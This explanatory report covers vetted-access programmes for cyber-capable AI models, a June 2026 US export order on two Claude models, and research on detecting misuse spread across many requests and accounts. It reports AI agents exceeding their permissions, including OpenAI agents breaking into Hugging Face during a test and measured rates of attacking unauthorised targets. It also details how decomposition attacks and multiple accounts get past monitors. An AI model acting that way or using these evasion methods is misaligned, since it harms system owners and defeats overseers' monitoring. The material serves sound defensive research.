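| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol itself had been trained to refuse them. Daybreak Blue instead helps with milder defensive work that the filters had been blocking by mistake. The test is also a better measure of whether a model will answer a request than of how well it answers.

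GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a Critical model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. Shao reported that this was more than five times as many Linux exploits as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

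*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that OpenAI at first limited the model to selected Daybreak Red customers, whose API requests had to come from approved networks by default. OpenAI planned to open it to all Red customers within weeks. In OpenAI's own tests, neither GPT-6 Cyber nor GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model it is based on, got past the fully hardened targets.

### Shared models and separate models

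If someone jailbreaks a company's public model, whether the access tiers still protect anything depends on what approved users have that the public doesn't. In a shared-model design, everyone uses the same model but approved users have some filters switched off, so a jailbreak of the public version can yield much of what the tier was protecting. In a separate-model design, only approved users can reach the stronger model, so a jailbreak of the public model gives an attacker only the weaker one.

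Anthropic currently sells Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to the public with safeguards that block most cyber work, and gives approved users the same models with fewer blocks. Mythos 5.1 is likewise identical to its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, apart from its more permissive safeguards, according to Liu in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. When users asked the earlier Fable 5 for help in finding flaws, the request went to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, teiss reported. A successful jailbreak would have had to prevent this switch as well as persuade Fable to answer.

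An attacker who wants Mythos without its safeguards can try to break the public model, Fable 5, or try to win approval, and will presumably choose whichever is cheaper. FAR.AI estimated that a broad jailbreak of Fable 5 would cost more than $14,000, which makes vetting worthwhile. If Fable were as cheap to break as Grok 4.5, few attackers would bother to apply. The lightest tier may be a weak point, because a borrowed identity costs far less than such a jailbreak, and an individual applying for Defense Access needs little more than an ID and a plausible account of their work. Someone who got in that way would still face monitoring and the remaining blocks on offensive work.

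Anthropic has some evidence that Fable's safeguards are strong. Claims Journal (2026) reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. But government testers had found a range of weaknesses in earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release. A narrower jailbreak may also be enough for someone who needs only one exploit.

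Glasswing originally used a separate model. Mythos Preview had no public version from 7 April to 9 June 2026, so even a perfect jailbreak of the best public Claude model would not have given anyone access to it. During those nine weeks, access control substituted for robustness. Anthropic largely acknowledged this when it expanded the scheme, writing that releasing such a model widely would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. The drawback was that nobody outside the chosen organisations could use the model for anything, including work unrelated to security.

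Soon afterwards Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. One way to reconcile the two decisions is that Anthropic had described the problem as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's safeguards were strong but much less precise. They blocked dual-use security work in general, including legitimate work. Vetting makes such broad safeguards easier to tolerate, because vetted professionals can do much of the work that the filters would otherwise block.

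OpenAI uses both designs. Daybreak Blue uses the same models as the public, while Daybreak Red has separate ones. Keeping Red's models separate protects less than it seems to, because they aren't far ahead of the general ones. In OpenAI's August tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits and at finding severe new flaws. Sol was better at finding flaws and reporting them in detail, and did best on a harder exploitation test under the standard limit on steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks. The security lab Irregular, which tested both, found them broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger.

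A jailbreak of Astra wouldn't give anyone GPT-6 Cyber, but it might give them most of the same skill, because Daybreak Red mainly restricts access to a model that will help. OpenAI therefore still relies on Astra's refusals. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company reported that Astra resists jailbreaks substantially better than Sol. Access tiers can replace robustness to jailbreaks while the strongest model has no public version of similar ability, but once it does, the tiers depend on how well the public version refuses harmful requests.

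Anthropic has also tried an arrangement in which customers never talk to the strong model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest situation because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product runs Mythos in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, so the user cannot ask for an exploit. This is probably safer than either kind of tier, although a list of severe flaws would also interest an attacker. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, so much of the protection depends on enforcing that condition.

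### Who is left out

The restrictions most disadvantage people without an employer or a compliance department. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford it, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on must cope with whatever automated tools find. Anthropic's rules partly support this complaint. Individuals, including skilled independent exploit developers, can apply only for Defense Access. A new testing firm can reach the Red Team tier in its first year only if it already has a strong credential, such as a CVE credit.

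OpenAI is more open on this point, at least on paper, because it accepts both individuals and organisations for Blue and Red. But *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, by jakubfras, notes that passing OpenAI's identity check does not guarantee access to the specialised models. OpenAI also offers subsidised access to nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

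Anthropic has responded mainly by offering help to people who don't have direct access. In August it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, and in October it began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. This should help find flaws, but someone still has to check each report and write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and a volunteer with a long queue of reports may need help with that work more than another scan. Claims Journal reported that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans found 5,500 more by October. But Anthropic (2026) conceded when it launched the free scans that the reduction in cyber risk was not yet sufficient.

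### When approved users go wrong

Vetting assesses people when they apply, but they may later become angry, short of money or vulnerable to blackmail, or a criminal may take over their computer. Each of these is unlikely for any one user, but the overall risk grows with the number of users. If all 200 or so Glasswing organisations moved into the Specialized tier and filled their 25 seats, about 5,000 people would have access. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of turning malicious or losing control of their account, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 39% (1 − 0.9999^5,000). Nobody has published the real rate, and one bad user wouldn't necessarily cause a disaster, but a tier of this size can't rely on vetting alone.

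Anthropic requires most participants in its vetted access programme to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. OpenAI combines its identity checks with monitoring and legal promises from customers about how they will use the models. Monitoring these accounts is harder than monitoring ordinary ones because an approved penetration tester's normal work looks like an attack. The reviewer needs to know whether the target's owner agreed to the test, which the conversation may not show.

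A model can also exceed its permissions when its user is honest. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while carrying out a task in OpenAI's own test environment. No check on users would have prevented that. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with easy targets it has no permission to attack. Riley reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its permissions in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, and that GPT-6 Cyber never did so when it also had safety instructions. The test is OpenAI's own, and real networks are messier, but the improvement in the model is large, and the access tier couldn't have provided it.

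### Private gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access gives AI companies a new kind of power, because they help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A security firm that Anthropic turns down may lose clients to one it approves. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so they may be judging potential competitors.

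Published criteria partly address concerns about the companies' discretion over access, and Anthropic's are now fairly detailed. Applicants can see that a FIRST membership counts and that a screenshot probably doesn't. OpenAI has responded by widening access. It says it aims to democratise frontier AI for defenders and argues that this is worth the added risk of weaker safeguards. Both approaches still leave the companies with discretion, so Shevlane's suggestion that governments or independent bodies set the rules still seems attractive. The US government already takes part in reviews for the Specialized tier, but this means a foreign bank that wants to run the most sensitive tests on its own systems may need approval from both an American company and the American government.

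A firm that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI or Google, which makes a refusal less serious but also gives a malicious applicant more than one chance.

### How long a head start lasts

The companies and their critics mostly agree that restricted access is only a temporary defence. Anthropic described Glasswing as giving defenders time to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors, and OpenAI has warned that this time is getting shorter. O'Shei objects that most software will still be exposed when comparable models become widely available.

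A company's own progress can also shorten the advantage that vetted users have. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted users on 10 August, and on 3 September it announced that Astra would reach ordinary paying customers within days. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, while Sol, the model GPT-5.6-Cyber was based on, solved 34. OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers. But by September, the safeguards on a public model were probably blocking more hacking ability than vetted users had received in August.

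The value of a few months depends on how quickly people fix the flaws the models find. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already shipped fixes for many of the 81 flaws when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, and browsers usually update themselves. A hospital with old equipment may wait years for a fix or never get one. Vetted access therefore most helps organisations that can act on the results quickly, and these tend to qualify most easily.

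### Vetted access for biology

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and approval for security work does not relax its biology safeguards. OpenAI announced special access for trusted life-science customers when it released GPT-5 in 2025. Proof of legitimate work is harder to define in the life sciences than in security. A security researcher can point to flaws they have reported or to permission from a system's owner, but a naturally occurring virus has no owner who could give permission. Most of the available evidence comes from institutions, such as a post at a university or drug company, a research grant, publications, or an institutional biosafety committee's approval for a particular experiment. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must also register with the government, and the FBI carries out security assessments of their staff.

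These documents show that someone belongs to a legitimate laboratory, but not that each of their questions is legitimate. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army infectious-disease laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had died without a trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the attacker would have passed almost any professional check. A mistake in biology may also have more lasting effects than one in computer security, where a software fix can make a leaked exploit useless. That strengthens the case for a separate model for biology, as Redwood Research proposed.

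## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order restricted access by nationality, whereas vetted-access programmes admit people based on evidence about their work. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

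### From release to return

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced both models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group in Project Glasswing. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cited a person close to the company who said that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

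A week earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. S&P Global (2026) reported that the order directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early access. The agencies had not finished designing the scheme when Fable 5 came out.

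At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

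Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained off limits, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that more than 100 companies and institutions were approved. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic still coordinated with the government after that over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

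By then Anthropic had made several changes and promises, which it listed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new filter that blocked over 99% of attempts to use the bypass that worried the government, but the filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It also promised officials early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is uncertain how much each of these influenced the decision to lift the restrictions. Lutnick's public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), mentioned only a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

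### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he cited. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason, but a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times (2026) noted that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

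The order treated access to a model as an export of it. But the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code. Mayer Brown notes that a bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

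For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the idea of a deemed export, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as sending it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases controlled technology, because the user never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department's best reply is probably that foreign rivals could train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the same rules do not treat handing over compiled software as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A cap on volume would also have addressed distillation more directly than a rule about nationality.

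An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

### Why the rule was hard to apply

Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". For an ordinary paying user, it would have had an email address, a payment card with a billing country, and a network address that gives a rough location, none of which shows citizenship. It had seen identity documents only from the users it had checked since April.

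The legal test was also more complicated than "foreign national" suggests. The export rules exclude citizens and lawful permanent residents (holders of a "green card") from their definition of a foreign person, along with some refugees. The licence requirement covered destinations outside the country as well as foreign persons within it, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported. Three invented users show how the attributes come apart:

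| User | Location | Billing address | Home | Citizenship | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on a work visa | Boston | Boston | Boston | France | Yes |
| Engineer with a green card | Boston | Boston | Boston | India | No |
| Engineer on a business trip | Paris | Boston | Boston | United States | Probably |

Anthropic could not have distinguished between the first two using the information it routinely held. The third is uncertain because Lutnick's wording covered exports to any destination, while Anthropic described the order as covering only foreign nationals.

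Asking every user for a document would have been of limited help. Most American driving licences don't prove citizenship, because states also issue them to foreign residents. An Indian passport proves that its holder is Indian, but not that they lack a green card. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. At Wybitul's maximum of $2 a check, each 100 million users would cost up to $200 million to check, and no company could process them in 90 minutes.

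Company accounts were harder still. Suppose a Boston software firm has 200 staff: 160 citizens and green-card holders, 30 people on work visas, and 10 in an office in Toronto. Anthropic sees one American customer with an American address. Blocking foreign network addresses would stop the Toronto staff from logging in, but not the 30 visa holders. If the firm has built Claude into an internal coding tool, all 200 people's requests may arrive from one server with one API key, and the block would miss the Toronto staff too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that such indirect use, including by automated agents, could count as a deemed export.

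The firm is better placed than Anthropic to apply the rule, because American employers must record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. But those records generally leave out independent contractors and staff hired abroad, and Anthropic would have to trust the firm to use the records properly. The firm would also have to split its teams by nationality. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

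Lutnick's second letter removed the difficulty by exempting whole organisations, including their foreign staff. Anthropic then only had to check whether a customer was on the list, which it could do.

### Who decides

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers at the administration's request. Including Anthropic's case, access to models had now been decided in three ways in June.

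When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it worked with the government but admitted customers through its own programme. A company it turned down could argue with Anthropic or go to a competitor. In the order of 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals and left Anthropic to identify them. Someone wrongly shut out could in principle prove their citizenship, and anyone affected could challenge the order in court, as the customer with Canadian staff did. In the annex of 26 June, the government itself named the customers allowed access, and an organisation left off the list had no published criterion to meet.

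It is less clear whether OpenAI or the government chose OpenAI's first customers. OpenAI described them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that it chose them and then told officials. But ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that it approved them one by one. According to these reports, the government was deciding by name who got access, without any formal order.

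OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. The administration then approved a wider release, and Sol reached the public on 9 July, according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI had agreed to a request, but it came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company's newest product. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, made the connection before a House committee in July, saying companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order. That makes the executive order's scheme a good deal less voluntary than its text suggests. Anthropic's Specialized Access tier still combines company and government choice in a milder form, with Anthropic reviewing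 applications together with the US government.

### The dispute over the evidence

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

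Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those other public models pose. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw "any factual basis" for the government's action. More than a hundred security and technology executives asked the administration to lift the order, writing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. The suspension interrupted Mythos users' searches for flaws in their own systems.

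The government's case rests on more than the Amazon report. Because the two models differed only in their safeguards, a foreign intelligence service with a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could have gained much of Mythos 5's hacking ability. Anthropic had called Mythos 5 the strongest cybersecurity model in the world and expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Mayer Brown is doubtful about the law but accepts that the public record gave the fear of diversion a factual basis. The administration also maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when officials raised the problem.

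Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that researchers from the same centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government, although the researchers may have reached that view only after the order. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to.

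Based on what is public, the critics have the stronger case about the Amazon finding. The general worry about a shared model was reasonable, but it applied equally on 9 June, when the government reportedly approved the release. The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to obtain. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability.

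Nationality was also a poor proxy for the danger Lutnick described. The rule shut out foreigners living in the United States, such as a French engineer in Boston, and almost everyone abroad, though very few of these people work for Chinese or Russian military intelligence. Intelligence services are also among the users best able to pay to use an American's identity. A strict nationality check would have added somewhat to their expenses, but it would have burdened everyone else far more.

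### A precedent for choosing customers

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria he had applied, whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who in the administration could restore access. Their letter, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Bloomberg Government that companies would end up "competing for political favors" instead of customers.

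Anthropic's history with the administration made the suspicion of favouritism more plausible. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist. But OpenAI, which had a less contentious relationship with the administration, also had to hold back a model, and this counts against the idea that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. Whether or not Lutnick favoured anyone, the method is open to objection because an official who can add or remove customers by private letter can favour some of them.

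### Identity checks as proof of citizenship

Anthropic began its identity checks in April, before the order, and the privacy policy covering them took effect on 8 July, a week after the controls ended. These dates don't support the conclusion of PixelMind AI (2026), a small technology site, that the company was preparing to restore Americans' access by having them prove their citizenship. The policy had come to public notice on 16 June, four days after the order.

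The site was right that the documents could serve that purpose. A provider can restrict access only by attributes it can verify, and in June Anthropic could not verify nationality for most of its users. The more passports it collects to enforce bans, the more users it could sort by citizenship if a government ordered it to again. Its inability to identify foreign users would then be a weaker reason to switch a model off for everyone, and would give those users less protection from being excluded.

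## An experiment in detecting misuse spread over many requests

A provider that knows exactly who its users are still has to notice when one of them is planning harm, and a filter that checks one request at a time may miss this. A user can split a harmful project into small questions that an honest student or engineer might ask, then combine the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that testing models one at a time misses this danger, because an attacker can send the difficult but innocent parts of a task to a well-guarded leading model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model without safeguards.

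*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much spreading misuse over many requests helps an attacker and how well a provider can detect it. One of its examples is the man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

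### How the researchers built the test

The test needed questions that a weak model without safeguards couldn't answer and that a well-guarded model would refuse. Existing collections were of little use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge.

Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong, permissive models gave the same answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused to answer, and weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates passed, which left 50 questions about biology. They made another 15 about cybersecurity. An answer counted as correct if the strong models agreed on it, so a few of the answers may be wrong.

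In the main experiment, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B divided each question into parts, sent them to a stronger model and combined the replies. The researchers compared this with asking the question directly and with four kinds of jailbreak, and gave each attack 12 calls to the stronger model per question. They tested seven target models. These are the shares of biology questions that the attacker got right against four of them:

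| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

A refusal counts as a wrong answer, and guessing among the four options would score 25%. Splitting outperformed jailbreaks by the widest margin on GPT-5, which refused almost everything when asked directly. Training a model to refuse openly harmful questions doesn't help much against an attacker who never asks one. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

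The attacker's gain also depends on which model they can already run. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the biology questions both by itself and with GPT-5's help. Llama 3.1 405B improved from 34% to 71%, partly because it had refused some of the questions when asked directly. On this test, a ban from OpenAI would not have lowered the score of an attacker able to run Qwen3-235B.

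### Judging a request and judging a user

The researchers first tried to detect the attack one request at a time, using Llama Guard 3, a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The test was harder than ordinary traffic would be, because the harmless requests came from splitting WMDP questions in the same way.

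In Redwood Research's example, monitors flag 5% of an attacker's 100 requests. Given these scores, that rate looks optimistic against someone who splits a task well, although a provider could use a stronger monitor than Llama Guard. Suppose that the provider accepts flags on 0.1% of harmless requests, as Redwood did, and that the suspicion scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUC of 0.60 would then flag about 0.3% of the harmful requests, and the chance of flagging at least one of the 100 would fall from Redwood's 99.4% to about 27%. With an AUC of 0.76, the chance would be about 84%.

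Brown and colleagues then gave the monitor a user's history. The simplest version read only the most recent requests, because a monitor can read only a limited amount at once. It worked when about half of the requests were harmful but failed when only a small share were. A better version kept the 30 most suspicious requests from each user, however old they were, and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for histories. The much smaller Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a history seems to help most when the judge can reason about it well.

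The advantage was largest when harmful requests were rare. When one request in 1,000 was harmful and each detector was set to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 0.3% of the flags on single requests were correct, compared with 13.9% of the flags based on histories. About six in seven of the flags based on histories were still wrong.

More recently, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether monitors flag misuse at the right moment. The study used about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work, including tasks that a user had split up within one conversation, and marked the period between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Most monitors caught 78% to 96% of the split tasks while flagging no more than 10% of harmless conversations. But even the best monitor raised its first flag within the marked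 period only about half the time, and one that caught 96% of the tasks raised its first flag in that period only 17% of the time.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag is a good reason to watch an account more closely but a poor reason to ban it. Most monitors also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the harm became apparent. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing wrong. A provider deciding what to do about the user might reasonably disagree, since a failed attempt is still evidence of the user's intent.

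### Spreading a task over several accounts

The benefits of judging a user's history depend on the provider being able to tie activity to a stable identity, such as an account, which Brown and colleagues state as an assumption. For example, suppose each request in a harmful project adds 0.1 to an account's suspicion score, and the provider flags the account when its score reaches 5. If someone used one account for a 200-request project, the provider would flag it after 50 requests, a quarter of the way through.

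If the attacker divides the 200 requests equally among five accounts, each account sends 40 and finishes with a score of 4, so the provider flags none of them. But if the provider can tell that the five accounts belong together and adds up their scores, the total reaches 5 at the 50th request, as it did with one account. Extra accounts also take money and effort to set up, and switching between them may look unusual.

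Linking accounts can create false alarms too. Suppose five colleagues share an office network, and ordinary work has given each of them a score of 1.5. If the provider mistakes them for one person, it adds their scores to get 7.5 and flags all five. The provider could instead lower the limit to 4 without linking accounts, but this would flag more honest people who use the service heavily.

*Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on stopping people from copying models, gives some idea of how close honest users come to such limits. In a simulation of 500 honest sessions, each with 50 medical questions, a limit of 0.5 on the paper's scale wrongly triggered in 1.3% of them. A limit of 0.6 triggered for none of four types of heavy user. But the 95th percentile score was 0.57 for the most demanding type, who asked for definitions in quick succession as if preparing for an exam.

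A provider that can't link accounts by their owners may still be able to link them by their requests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, first built an attack in which a weaker open model coordinated several GPT-5.2 agents, each working separately on a harmless-looking job. The weaker model solved 37% to 40% of a set of difficult hacking exercises with the agents' help and none without it. At modest false-positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught only 20% of these attacks, though it caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation.

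In this defence, an ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. Software then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and groups it with similar material from other accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. Because this review is rare, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

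With ten harmless conversations for every attacking one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar error rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every attacking one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, and each refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. Attacks presumably make up an even smaller share of conversations on real services. The new monitor also helped against jailbreaks, because people who tried to break it reused similar prompts under different user names.

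A month earlier, *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported good results without using any information about identity. The team trained software to recognise when differently worded requests served the same harmful aim. It detected more than 76% of harmful aims with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

A later study by the same lead author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), was much less encouraging. It assembled 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code that the attacker needed. Each defence could block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On the main test, the best defence within the limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed, while adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor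 stopped none. The tasks were artificial, and the adapted clustering monitor had access only to requests, not the agents' actions, so it may do better in practice.

The underlying problem is that a provider can't see who receives the answers. Suppose three accounts each request a different piece of code. They may belong to one attacker who will combine the pieces, or to three unrelated people. If the provider sees the same requests from the same accounts in both cases, any rule it uses must treat them alike, however well its monitor interprets the requests.

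Sun and colleagues express the resulting trade-off as a formula. Let *D* be the number of harmless requests a provider would have to block to stop every attack, and *B* the number it is willing to block. If attackers and honest users all arrive under new, unrecognisable identities, and the attacker gets one try, the attacker's best task has a success rate of at least 1 − *B*/*D*, even against an ideal defence. In their data, *D* was 1,998, or 17.54% of the matched harmless requests. A provider willing to block 1% of them could block about 114, so the attacker's best task would still succeed at least about 94% of the time.

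But if honest users keep returning under identities the provider recognises while the attacker uses new ones, an ideal defence could stop every attack by blocking only about 0.80% of the matched requests. A stable identity also helps honest users, because the provider has less reason to suspect them. This figure again assumes that the attacker gets only one try. With two tries the attacker succeeds 37% of the time, and with sixteen, 92%. A provider therefore also has to limit retries or make new identities hard to obtain.

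### Why most flags can be wrong

When abuse is rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting network break-ins, and it applies equally to AI accounts. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it flags 90 abusive accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is 90 ÷ 1,090, or about 8%. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would shut out about 11 innocent users for every abusive one.

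This detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, yet 92% of its flags are wrong. The two figures are easy to confuse, and a table in the benchmark by Brown and colleagues labels the share of wrong flags as the false-positive rate.

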